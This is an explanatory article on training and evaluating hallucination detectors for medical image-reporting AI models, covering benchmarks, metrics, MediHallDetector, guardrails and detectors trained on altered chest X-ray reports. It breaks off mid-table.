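# Training medical vision-language models to detect hallucinations

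## Medical image models, their errors, and what it means to flag one

A medical vision-language model is a neural network that takes a medical image and text as input and writes text in response. Given a chest X-ray, it can answer a question about the heart or draft the report that a radiologist would otherwise write. These models sometimes make false statements, such as describing fluid, fractures or earlier scans that do not exist, in the same fluent prose as their correct ones. One response is to train a network to detect these errors, using examples of correct and incorrect output. Such a system has a generator, the model whose answer or report is being checked, and a detector, which judges whether an answer, a sentence or a finding is wrong. The detector can be a separate network or part of the generator.

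### How the models work

Most generators of this kind have three parts. An image encoder divides the image into small patches and converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its appearance. A connector, often a network of one or two layers, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes a reply one word fragment at a time, choosing each fragment based on the converted image, the user's question and the text so far.

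Google's MedGemma is typical. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a 400-million-parameter encoder, MedSigLIP, that supplies images to the language model Gemma 3. Some encoders do more. The supplement to *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes AIRead, a commercial model from the Korean company Soombit.ai, whose encoder locates regions that may be abnormal and assigns them to 61 categories of finding before the language model writes anything.

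Researchers test these models mainly on two tasks. One is visual question answering, in which the model answers one question about one image. *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024), which introduced the detector MediHallDetector, gives an example in which the model is asked what the organ at the bottom of an image does. The model answers that the organ stores urine, but the reference answer, which the researchers treat as correct, is that it digests food, absorbs water and excretes waste. The model's answer alone does not show whether it mistook one organ for another or recognised the organ but got its function wrong.

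In report generation, the model describes the whole scan. A short chest X-ray report might read: "The heart is enlarged. There is a small pleural effusion on the left. No pneumothorax." A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space, which can collapse the lung. Each sentence in the report makes a separate claim, so some can be right while others are wrong.

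### Hallucinations and omissions

A hallucination here is a statement in the output that the image or the medical facts do not support. An omission is a finding in the image that the output leaves out. If the X-ray described in the short report above also showed a nodule in the right lung, all three sentences could be true, but the report would still be dangerous because it doesn't mention the nodule.

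Researchers disagree about whether an omission is a kind of hallucination. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) counts the omission of essential information as hallucination, and *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) lists missed findings among its examples. The MediHallDetector paper separates the two when it discusses reports. Under this view, a model that writes only that a chest X-ray shows ribs, lungs and a heart has told the clinician almost nothing, but it has not hallucinated. However, the same paper's severity scale mentions omissions under "critical" hallucinations. Separating omissions from hallucinations is more useful for thinking about detectors, because they call for different kinds of checking.

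A sentence-level detector takes the image and one sentence of the report at a time, and returns a verdict on each sentence. It cannot flag the missing nodule because no sentence mentions it, so even a perfect detector of this design would pass the report. Working with smaller units does not solve this problem. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that estimates risk phrase by phrase, for both reports and answers, but it can only score phrases that appear in the text.

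Experiments on text show that language models can be much worse at detecting omitted facts than added or altered ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check clinical notes against the transcript of a consultation. The test used 500 pairs of notes, each pair differing by a single error, which was an omitted fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered one in 202. Across eight checker designs, the rate at which the checker scored the flawed note below the correct one was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance. These checkers saw the whole note and the whole transcript, so they had the information they needed to notice an omission. Detection improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two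 such methods still caught only 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission.

The remedy is harder to apply to images because a scan does not state its facts in words, as a transcript does. To list what a report ought to mention, a detector would have to find the abnormalities itself, which is the radiologist's original task. The detector in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) judges the findings that a report names, and the paper leaves omitted findings to future work.

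### How often the errors occur

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on chest X-rays from 478 adults. The patients had come to the emergency department of a Seoul hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025, and had a CT scan the same day. Each model wrote a report on each X-ray without any clinical information. Three thoracic radiologists then viewed the X-ray and rated the five reports and the original radiologist's report in random order, without knowing who or what had written each one.

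The study counts as hallucination only information that nobody could obtain from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, the patient's history, or a measurement. If a model reports a pneumothorax that is not there, that counts as a false finding, which the radiologists scored separately under RADPEER, an American College of Radiology peer-review scale. The table gives the hallucination rate beside the share of ratings in the worst RADPEER category, an unacceptable and clinically significant miss.

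| Source of report | Hallucination (% of ratings) | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss (% of ratings) | Median length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1 | 13.9 | 5 |
| AIRead | 0.3 | 5.3 | 10 |
| MedGemma | 5.4 | 16.8 | 275 |
| Lingshu | 11.0 | 43.0 | 32 |
| MedVersa | 12.3 | 25.9 | 46 |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 19 |

The hallucination percentages are shares of 1,425 ratings, three for each of 475 patients. The study excluded three patients whose original reports contained measurements. According to the study, the single hallucination in the radiologists' column was one reader's interpretation of a false-positive finding.

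In the two error columns, a low hallucination rate can accompany a high rate of serious misses. Radiologists almost never invented an earlier scan, yet nearly 14 percent of the ratings of their reports recorded a serious miss. Lingshu hallucinated less often than MAIRA-2 but had far more serious misses. Its reports mentioned none of the nine pneumothoraces that CT confirmed, and a hallucination rate does not count such omissions. A detector that removed every hallucination in this sense would leave most of the dangerous reports in place.

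AIRead's result calls for some caution because Soombit.ai appears among the authors' affiliations, the data come from one hospital, and the three raters were authors. They rated the reports blind, but may have guessed the source of reports as different in length as five words and 275 words.

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with hallucinations in 74.4 percent of 2,520 responses. The study tested seven models, mostly general chat systems such as ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, on 180 single images divided equally among radiographs, CT and MRI. It asked each model for the most likely diagnosis twice per image, once with the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and complaint added. Hallucination rates ranged from 51.7 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 82.8 percent for Perplexity AI.

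The difference between 17.4 and 74.4 percent does not measure the benefit of medical training. Von der Stück and colleagues counted any fabricated finding, the same thing Lim and colleagues scored elsewhere, and fabricated findings account for nearly all of their total. They chose images for a decisive abnormality, whereas about a third of the Seoul X-rays had been read as normal, and they used models available between December 2024 and March 2025. One of their seven models, LLaVA-Med, was biomedical, and it hallucinated in 73.6 percent of its responses.

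The measured error rate depends on the task as much as on the definition of hallucination. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested newer general models on 856 chest X-rays and counted omissions as hallucinations. When asked for a full description, GPT-5.1 made at least one error in 86.9 percent of its outputs and Gemini 3 Flash in 95.7 percent. When asked whether one named finding was present, they were wrong in 29.8 and 20.8 percent of outputs, respectively. A long description has many more chances for error than a yes-or-no answer, so a per-output rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much each output contained.

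### What "multitask" and "its own errors" mean

Papers on trained detectors often describe the training as multitask, meaning that one network learns several tasks at once, but they use the word for three different arrangements.

MediHallDetector was trained on a mixture of ordinary medical questions and reports and examples of hallucinations that annotators had labelled by type. The ordinary material is meant to teach a general model about medical images, and the trained model detects hallucinations in other models' text.

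A detector can also predict where a finding is. The network of Mahmood and colleagues takes an image and a finding, such as edema in the lungs, and predicts whether the finding is real and the coordinates of a box marking its location. The box is meant to tie the verdict to a particular part of the image, and it gives a radiologist something to inspect.

Training one network both to answer questions and to verify answers comes closest to producing a model that can detect its own mistakes. The generator and the detector share an encoder and a language model, so training on one task also changes the network that performs the other.

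A hospital would like the model that drafts a report to flag its own likely errors. Most trained detectors have instead been tested on other models' errors, which may be easier to catch. The test set for MediHallDetector consisted of 300 outputs from three other models, and Mahmood and colleagues applied their detector to reports from seven other generators. Success on these tests shows that a network can recognise another model's mistakes. A generator whose encoder misses a faint nodule may miss it again when checking its own report, whereas a separate detector has some chance of seeing it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prompted six models to check their own answers without any training for the task, and the models accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong ones on average.

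### With and without the reference answer

Detectors also differ in their inputs. MediHallDetector is reference-based, meaning that it takes the reference answer along with the image, the question and the generator's answer. This is useful for grading models on a benchmark, where the reference answer already exists, but a clinic that had the correct report would not need a generated one. Clinical use therefore requires reference-free detection, in which the detector receives only the image, the question and the generator's answer. Jin and colleagues use reference-free detection and turn to the reference answer only afterwards, to check whether each verdict was right. The detector of Mahmood and colleagues also needs no reference answer once trained.

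Detecting hallucinations is easier when the detector can see the reference answer, because it can then do much of the task by comparing two texts. A high score may not mean that it can interpret the image. Results from reference-based tests are therefore weak evidence of how the same detector would perform in a clinic, where it would have no reference answer.

A reference answer can also be wrong. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Radiology reports probably contain errors too, since Lim and colleagues' readers found many serious misses in reports written by radiologists. If a study treats such reports as the truth, a detector that correctly flags a mistake in a report is scored as wrong.

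### Measuring a detector

Suppose a generator produces 100 outputs, 70 correct and 30 wrong, and a detector sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong outputs | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the detector passes as correct, which here is 12 of 30, or 40 percent. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 12 of 75, or 16 percent, and depends on the quality of the generator as well as the detector. Jin and colleagues call the false acceptance rate the false positive rate, because for them a positive verdict is an acceptance. In papers where a positive verdict means "error found", a false positive is a false alarm, meaning a correct output flagged as wrong.

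Plain accuracy here is 81 percent, since the detector accepts 63 correct outputs and rejects 18 wrong ones, out of 100 in total. But a detector that accepted everything would score 70 percent. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of correct outputs accepted (63 of 70, or 90 percent) with the share of wrong outputs rejected (18 of 30, or 60 percent). By this measure, the detector scores 75 percent, and one that accepts everything scores 50 percent, the same as chance.

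Wang and Li's data show why this matters in practice, although their example concerns models that answer questions rather than detectors. The correct answer to 79 percent of their yes-or-no questions was yes. LLaVA-NeXT, a general open-source model, said yes by default, so its error rate was only 20.9 percent, compared with 29.8 percent for GPT-5.1. However, its balanced accuracy was 50.0 percent, compared with 74.2 percent for GPT-5.1.

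Many detectors produce a risk score instead of a verdict, and the user must choose a threshold above which to reject an output. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates these scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. The 100 outputs above form 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. If the wrong output had the higher score in 1,785 of them and there were no ties, the AUROC would be 0.85. A detector that assigned scores at random would get about 0.5. When a detector gives only two verdicts, the AUROC equals the balanced accuracy, which is 0.75 in the table.

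A good AUROC does not determine the false acceptance rate. With the same scores, a hospital could lower the threshold to catch more of the 30 wrong outputs, but it would then usually reject more of the 70 correct ones, and a radiologist would have to recheck each of those.

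## Mixing error detection with question answering and reporting

*Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, published in June 2024, introduced multitask training to build a hallucination detector for medical images. The researchers, most of them at Fudan University, produced a labelled dataset called Med-HallMark, a severity measure called the MediHall Score, and MediHallDetector, a model that assigns the severity labels automatically. Later systems use different labels, data and base models, and some have dropped the mixture of tasks. The 2024 paper still matters because it includes an ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the training data to see what each part contributed.

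### The questions and labels in Med-HallMark

Med-HallMark contains four types of question, 7,341 in all. The examples in this table are invented.

| Question type | Number | What the question does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2,871 | Asks directly about the image | "Is the heart enlarged?" |
| Confidence-weakening | 1,350 | Adds wording that casts doubt on the answer | "This may be impossible to tell, but is the heart enlarged?" |
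| Counterfactual | 1,320 | Assumes something false | "Which lobe contains the tumour?", asked about healthy lungs |
| Image description | 1,800 | Asks for a full description | "Describe this chest X-ray." |

The confidence-weakening and counterfactual questions, which make up 36 percent of the total, are meant to provoke errors. They are worth testing because a clinician can easily ask a question with a false premise, but a hallucination rate measured on Med-HallMark does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

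To obtain real errors instead of artificial ones, the researchers collected answers from LLaVA-Med, a biomedical version of the general model LLaVA, and three doctors corrected them. The mistakes in the dataset therefore reflect the tendencies of one model.

Five labels grade hallucinations by severity, and a sixth marks correct statements. Each label has a weight between 0 and 1. The examples are again invented.

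| Label | Weight | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 0.0 | Misjudging whether the image is normal, misidentifying or inventing an organ, inventing disease in a normal image | Reporting pneumonia in healthy lungs |
| Critical | 0.2 | Wrong organ function or type of disease, or an invented extra lesion in an abnormal image | Adding a fracture to an X-ray that shows only pneumonia |
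| Attribute | 0.4 | Wrong size, shape, position or number | Placing a left-sided effusion on the right |
| Prompt-induced | 0.6 | An error that the wording of the question brought about | Naming a lobe for a tumour that does not exist |
| Minor | 0.8 | Wrong type of image or method of acquisition | Calling a CT scan an MRI scan |
| Correct | 1.0 | No hallucination | Reporting an effusion that is there |

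Some errors are hard to place on this scale. In the paper's example, the model described a digestive organ as storing urine. The error is catastrophic if the model misidentified the bowel as the bladder, and critical if it identified the bowel correctly but got its function wrong.

The prompt-induced level has a different problem, because it describes the cause of an error while the other levels describe its content. Suppose a user asks about a tumour in healthy lungs and the model describes one. The patient could come to the same harm as if the model had invented the tumour unprompted, but the prompted error has a weight of 0.6 and the unprompted one has a weight of 0.0. These weights may be a fair way to grade a model's robustness, but they are a poor guide to how urgently a radiologist should look at the output.

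### The MediHall Score

For a single answer, the MediHall Score is the weight of its label. For a report of N sentences, where S₁ is the weight of the first sentence and so on, it is the average:

MediHall Score = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

Suppose a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart, a small pleural effusion on the left, and no other abnormalities. A generator writes four sentences about the image.

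| Sentence | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "The heart is enlarged." | Correct | 1.0 |
| "There is a small pleural effusion on the right." | Attribute | 0.4 |
| "There is a fracture of the left clavicle." | Critical | 0.2 |
| "No pneumothorax." | Correct | 1.0 |

The weights add up to 2.6, so the report scores 0.65. A plain count of correct sentences would give 0.5 and would penalize the wrong side and the imaginary fracture equally.

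The average has its own weakness, because harmless sentences dilute serious errors. If the generator added six true but unimportant sentences to this report, the score would rise to 8.6 / 10, or 0.86, even though both errors remained. A ten-sentence report with one catastrophic error scores 0.90, higher than the 0.85 for a four-sentence report whose only error is an effusion on the wrong side. This matters when comparing generators because their reports differ so much in length, as they did in the Seoul study of emergency X-rays.

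Omissions don't affect the score either, because it averages only over the sentences in the report. If the generator had also missed a lung nodule, the score would still be 0.65.

*CoMT* (2024), a paper by other researchers on reducing hallucinations in report generation, also dates from June 2024 and uses a modified version of the score. It includes only the catastrophic, critical and attribute levels, with weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The four-sentence report scores 0.725 under those weights instead of 0.65, so MediHall Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *CoMT* also replaced MediHallDetector with GPT-4 and Gemini, which each judged every sentence, and three experienced doctors decided the cases where the two models disagreed.

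### Training MediHallDetector

MediHallDetector started as LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general vision-language model with about seven billion parameters. Its image encoder, CLIP, was trained on photographs and captions from the web. The researchers left the weights of the encoder and the connector unchanged and fine-tuned the language model for two passes through the training data.

This single stage mixed three kinds of data. One was ordinary task data, in which the model answers medical questions and writes reports. The other two taught it to detect hallucinations, one through annotated examples and the other through instructions to judge an answer and name the type of error.

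Mixing such different tasks is easy in a model that produces text. During fine-tuning, each update to the language model's weights makes the correct next fragment of the target text more probable. For an ordinary question the target is the answer, and for a detection example it is a label such as "attribute". Both kinds of example train the same weights, without a separate output layer.

A reasonable argument for including ordinary question-answering and report-writing data is that a general model may not know what a normal mediastinum (the space between the lungs) looks like, or that "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" mean the same thing. Without that knowledge it can hardly tell whether an answer is wrong, and detection examples alone might teach it to recognise the typical wording of errors. Question answering and report writing require the model to connect medical terms with images.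 But with the encoder frozen, the language model can only learn to make better use of the image vectors it already receives, and it cannot recover details the encoder does not pass on.

### What the detector receives

MediHallDetector's input includes the reference answer, so the paper tested it only as an evaluator of other models. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) also discusses using it as an evaluator, to reduce the human labour of assessing hallucinations.

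A detector that sees the reference answer can find many errors by comparing the two answers, without using the image. For example, if the question is whether there is a pleural effusion, the reference answer "No" contradicts the generator's answer "Yes, a small one on the left". The image may still help with the severity label, since an invented effusion is catastrophic in a normal scan and critical in an abnormal one. It also helps when the generator makes a claim that the reference answer doesn't cover, such as adding that a rib looks fractured when the reference answer is "No effusion".

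Two simple experiments would show how much the detector relies on each input. Removing the reference answer would show how it might perform in a clinic. Removing the image would show whether it uses the scan at all, because a detector that scored equally well without the image would be comparing texts. The researchers report neither experiment in the paper or its appendix, so their results cannot support the claim that multitask training produces a model that can use a scan to detect errors.

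### Agreement with human labels

The researchers compared MediHallDetector's labels for the test outputs with human labels. They did the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two general models from OpenAI that other studies often used as judges, and reported that MediHallDetector did better than both. GPT-3.5 accepts only text, so it could not have checked anything against a scan, and both OpenAI models are now several generations out of date. The result supports the modest conclusion that in 2024, a seven-billion-parameter model with specific training could apply this labelling scheme better than much larger models without it. Part of that advantage could come from learning the scheme itself, including its less obvious rules about which errors count as critical.

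The researchers also ran the detector on the test outputs three times and report 93.88 percent consistency. That matches 276 of 294 outputs, which suggests that the test set had 294 usable cases. Consistency is useful in an evaluator because small differences between generators are hard to interpret when scores change between runs. But it doesn't measure whether the labels are right, since a detector that labeled every output as correct would be perfectly consistent.

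### The evidence for mixing the tasks

The ablation is the only direct test of the multitask claim. It compares detectors trained on different combinations of the three kinds of data, but the results table takes some work to interpret. The text lists seven configurations, while the table has six rows. Some cells seem to contain fractions where the others contain percentages. The "ACC" column gives a value for each severity label, and these values behave like recall (the share of outputs with that label that the detector identified). The values in the "Recall" column fit neither recall nor precision (the share of the detector's uses of a label that were right).

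The "ACC" values allow a partial reconstruction. For example, 1.14 percent matches one correct verdict out of 88. Together, the values fit groups of 67 catastrophic, 7 critical, 45 attribute, 73 prompt-induced, 14 minor and 88 correct outputs, or 294 in all. Multiplying each percentage by the size of its group gives the number of correct labels in each row. The totals below were calculated from the table and do not appear in the paper.

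| Training data | Correct labels (of 294) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 236 | 80% |
| Row e, probably the mixture without ordinary task data | 218 | 74% |
| Row f, the other candidate for that mixture | 209 | 71% |

Rows e and f are uncertain because the text and the table don't match. If the rows followed the order of the text exactly, row c would be the model trained on ordinary task data alone. But its values add up to 202 correct labels, or 69 percent, and a model that had never seen a severity label is unlikely to do so well. Row c is probably the model trained only on detection instructions. Shifting the rows to fit this reading makes row e the mixture without ordinary task data.

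On this reading, adding ordinary questions and reports raised accuracy from 74 to 80 percent, or from 71 to 80 percent if row f is the right comparison. Both differences favour the multitask claim, but 294 outputs are too few to estimate them precisely. If the samples were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about −1 to 13 percentage points for the smaller difference and about 2 to 16 for the larger. The configurations presumably labelled the same outputs, so a paired analysis could be more precise, but it would require each configuration's verdict on each output.

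The gain could also come simply from more training. Removing one kind of data makes the training set smaller, and if every configuration ran for two epochs, the smaller sets also gave the model fewer updates. A fair test would replace the ordinary task data with an equal amount of extra detection data. If the original mixture still performed better, the benefit would have to come from learning the other tasks.

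If row c shows the results of training on detection instructions alone, that training gives 69 percent accuracy, and the other two kinds of data together add about 12 points.

Some parts of the table have too few cases to interpret. The critical group has about seven, so a single verdict changes its recall by 14 percentage points. A claim that one mixture is better at finding critical hallucinations would rest on one or two outputs.

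The 80 percent accuracy also does not give MediHallDetector's false acceptance rate, the share of hallucinations it labels correct. The detector chooses among six labels, so calling an attribute error critical counts as a mistake even though a user would still see a warning, whereas calling it correct would give the user no warning. The table does not separate these two kinds of mistake. MediHallDetector clearly did much better than a detector that labelled everything correct, which would have scored about 30 percent because that share of the test outputs was correct.

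About a quarter of the test outputs carry the "prompt-induced" label, which a detector can partly predict from the question. When the question contains a false premise and the answer conflicts with the reference, "prompt-induced" is a good guess even without medical knowledge.

### Using error detection to improve reports

MediHallDetector used ordinary tasks to improve detection. Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues (2025) tried the reverse in *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*, using detection to improve reporting. They asked GPT-4o to describe endoscopy images of the digestive tract, covering 12 diagnostic questions on topics such as polyps, bleeding and inflammation. Four gastroenterologists then marked and corrected each sentence that contained an error. Only 30 percent of the descriptions were entirely correct,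 and 68 percent mixed right and wrong sentences. This mixture made the descriptions good training material, because a model could not learn to accept or reject whole reports.

Khanal and colleagues fine-tuned four open models of about seven billion parameters in two ways, with 1,450 images for training and 366 for testing. In the standard version, the model learned to write the corrected report. In the "hallucination-aware" version, it learned to find the wrong sentences in GPT-4o's description and then correct them. They compared the results by having ChatGPT extract answers to the 12 questions from each report and check them against the corrected answers.

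| Model | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | Detection and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.9% | 83.1% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 65.2% | 83.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 67.6% | 83.3% | 90.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 55.3% | 82.9% | 88.4% |

The detection-and-correction versions of all four models scored five to eight points higher than the standard fine-tuned versions. But at test time, the detection-and-correction versions apparently started from GPT-4o's description, while the standard versions wrote from scratch. Measures of word overlap with the corrected reports also suggest this. On ROUGE-L, where 1 means identical wording, GPT-4o's descriptions scored 0.87, the detection-and-correction versions 0.85 to 0.89, and the standard versions only 0.50 to 0.55.

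GPT-4o's own descriptions are a better baseline, and they were already 86.0 percent accurate by the same test. The best model, though much smaller than GPT-4o, corrected some of GPT-4o's errors and raised accuracy by 4.9 points. This does not show that learning to detect errors makes a model better at writing its own reports.

The format of the task also mattered. Khanal and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6-7B to answer the 12 questions directly, with no training in error detection, and it scored 87.9 percent, only three points below the version trained to detect and correct errors.

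A clinical expert who rated 30 reports from each version of LLaVA on a five-point scale saw even less difference. The reports averaged 3.24 after standard fine-tuning and 3.36 after training in detection and correction. The paper measures the quality of the finished reports but does not give the share of wrong sentences that the models flagged, so readers cannot calculate a false acceptance rate.

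*MedHallTune* (2025) applied the same idea at a much larger scale, with about a million instruction pairs for fine-tuning generators to hallucinate less. Some of the pairs contain hallucinations and others are sound. Doctors checked every output for Med-HallMark, but that was not possible at this size, so the scoring was done by GPT-4o, which also makes mistakes.

### Several teachers for one detector

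The most elaborate recent version of multitask training is a guardrail, a model that checks another model's response before a user acts on it. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a guardrail for medical text and images, in sizes of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The guardrail takes a response, the available context and the criteria to apply, and returns "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a reason. The context can include the patient's history, a scan or a laboratory report. As defined, the task does not require a reference answer, which makes the guardrail closer to clinical use than MediHallDetector.

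MediHallDetector and LingSante also differ in their mix of tasks. MediHallDetector was trained to answer questions and write reports, in the hope that this would help it judge answers and reports. The LingSante team chose tasks that are steps in checking a response. They trained one teacher model to make overall safety judgements, and six specialised models, which they call experts, to handle medical rules, calculations, hallucinations about text and images, searches for outside evidence, the location of errors, and the extraction of information from reports and images.

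Two of the report's examples show why one task may not be enough. In one, a response gives the value for the enzyme creatine kinase as 204.50 units per litre, but the laboratory report lists that value for a different enzyme and 39.00 for creatine kinase. To catch this error, a detector has to read the document accurately and match each number to its test. In the other, a response claims that a CT scan shows free air and leaked contrast, and the detector has to judge whether anything in the image supports the claim.

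The hallucination expert is the model most similar to MediHallDetector. It covers eight categories of error, including visual errors, faulty clinical reasoning, fabricated evidence and critical omissions. Much of its training data comes from existing collections of medical questions, which the researchers turned into error-detection tasks. For each question, they prepared two responses with mostly the same wording, one of which contains a single hallucination. The two responses are separate training examples, and the model has to judge each against the evidence. Because they have nearly the same length and style, the model gains little from associating a particular style with wrong answers.

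The researchers noticed that their model sometimes cited the right evidence, explained it well and then gave the wrong verdict. Ordinary fine-tuning treats the verdict as a few fragments of text among many, so a wrong verdict after a good explanation adds little to the total loss, the quantity that training reduces. They added a second term for the verdict alone. If s⁺ is the model's score for the right label and s⁻ its score for the wrong one, the extra loss for that example is:

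log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

When the right and wrong labels have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the right label leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if the wrong label leads by two, so training raises the right label's score relative to the wrong one's. A multiplier sets the weight of this term relative to the ordinary loss.

A single student model then learns from all seven teachers in two stages. In the first, it imitates examples written by the teacher responsible for each type of task. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own judgements and the relevant teacher scores every text fragment. The training signal is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the fragment minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a fragment a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is log 2, or about 0.69, and training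 makes the fragment more likely. If the teacher's probability is lower than the student's, training makes the fragment less likely. After training, the student works without the teachers.

This second stage teaches the student to correct how it judges responses. The responses come from the task data, so this stage does not train the student to detect errors in its own reports.

The LingSante expert that locates errors can also report omissions. It numbers the sentences of a response and marks a missing warning by the position where it belongs, so "3.5" means between the third and fourth sentences. While preparing its data, the team found that 82.3 percent of the errors in 1,339 annotated examples fell in the last third of the text. A model trained on those examples could have learned to associate errors with the end of a response, so the researchers created additional examples with errors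 in other positions.

The guardrail has to answer "Unsafe" whenever the evidence is missing or contradictory, even if it has found no definite error. This rule affects how to interpret the results because it should reduce false acceptances but also turns some correct responses into false alarms, which a busy clinic would have to check.

On the team's own benchmark, the guardrail's three sizes achieved mean F1 scores of 82.3, 82.4 and 87.4 percent. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. The benchmark has 11 parts covering safety, compliance with rules and medical ethics, and eight of them contain only text. Its 14,588 records refer to only 578 different images. A high average may therefore come more from judging text than from interpreting scans, so it is weak evidence that the guardrail can find a false statement in a radiology report.

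### Separating the image from the report

Some later work divides the task between models instead of training one network to do everything. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) presents RAD-LINTER, in which an image classifier scores the X-ray for a set of possible findings. A small language model then reads the report, works out how it describes each finding, and decides whether the text agrees with the scores, without having to interpret the image itself.

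For this narrower task, 1,816 training examples were enough. In a controlled test, the trained model correctly classified 98.5 percent of pairs of reports and scores as consistent or inconsistent, compared with 80.5 percent for hand-written rules that used the same scores. The difference shows that training helps with reading reports, where a phrase such as "no longer seen" can make a keyword search fail.

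However, the 98.5 percent figure measures agreement between the text and the classifier, and the classifier can be wrong. If it misses a nodule that the report also fails to mention, the two agree and the checker flags nothing. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* leaves the most important tests for clinical use to future work: applying the checker to images with their own reports, having radiologists judge its warnings, and measuring whether the warnings help clinicians correct errors. RAD-LINTER does have a practical advantage over a single multitask network, because a developer can look at the scores and see whether the classifier or the language model caused a wrong warning.

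Other methods don't train a detector. *VIHD* (2026) detects hallucinations in answers to medical questions by intervening in the visual information the generator uses. *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (2026) tests statements against evidence that might contradict them, and reports an average AUROC 3.9 percentage points higher than existing methods on four medical datasets. Neither method needs labelled hallucinations, so a hospital could apply either one to a new generator without paying doctors to annotate that generator's mistakes.

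*Med-StepBench* (2026) is larger than earlier benchmarks, with more than a million pairs of images and statements from cancer patients' PET/CT scans, which combine a map of metabolic activity with an anatomical image. It divides diagnosis into four stages: locating the anatomy, identifying a lesion, describing its features and drawing a conclusion. Med-HallMark gives each answer or sentence a single label, which cannot show at which of these stages the reasoning failed. On Med-StepBench, current models were especially easily misled by intermediate explanations that were clinically plausible but wrong.

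A shortage of labelled errors has limited trained detectors from the start. Med-HallMark relied on three doctors and one generator's mistakes, and its test set contained only about seven critical hallucinations. Mahmood and colleagues avoided this shortage by changing the findings and their locations in correct radiology reports, which produces as many labelled errors as a detector needs.

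## Detectors trained on deliberately altered reports

Producing a labelled error by altering a correct report takes almost no effort, because whoever changes "effusion on the left" to "effusion on the right" knows which words are now false. Mahmood and colleagues made more than 27 million false findings this way to train their fact-checking model for chest X-ray reports, which predicts whether a finding is real and where it lies. *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same model, gives more detail on the training and adds a step that rewrites faulty reports.

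### From sentences to findings

The earliest of these detectors checked whole sentences. For *Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Reports* (2023), Mahmood, Machado Reyes and colleagues made three false versions of each of 2,557 chest X-ray reports from Indiana University. One version added a finding, one replaced a finding with another, and one reversed a finding, so that "There is pneumothorax" became "There is no pneumothorax". CLIP, a network that converts images and text into comparable vectors, encoded the image and each sentence. A simple classifier then labelled each pair real or fake.

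The classifier was right on 84 percent of test pairs, but 72 percent of the pairs were real, so labeling every pair real would have scored 72 percent. Its recall averaged 0.77 over the two classes. By these figures, the classifier labeled roughly 40 percent of the false sentences as real.

Checking whole sentences also caused problems. Radiologists often put several findings in one sentence, so a single false finding can lead the classifier to reject the true ones with it. A classifier trained on one hospital's reports may also depend on that hospital's phrasing. The later model therefore checks findings one at a time, each expressed in a standard vocabulary.

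### Making the false findings

An extraction program reduces a sentence such as "There is moderate pulmonary edema on the right", where edema is fluid in the lung tissue, to a short label: pulmonary edema, present, right lung. The vocabulary allows 101,088 labels and maps different wordings to one term, so "pulmonary vasculature engorged" becomes "vascular congestion". A second program locates 36 anatomical regions in the image and supplies a box around the right lung. Four numbers give the box's position, width and height as fractions of the image size.

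The researchers then alter the finding in three ways.

| Version | Finding given to the network | Target box | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Edema present | The right lung | 1 (real) |
| Reversed | Edema absent | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (fake) |
| Relocated | Edema present | A place where another patient had edema | 0 (fake) |
| Substituted | Lung cyst present | A place where another patient had a lung cyst | 0 (fake) |

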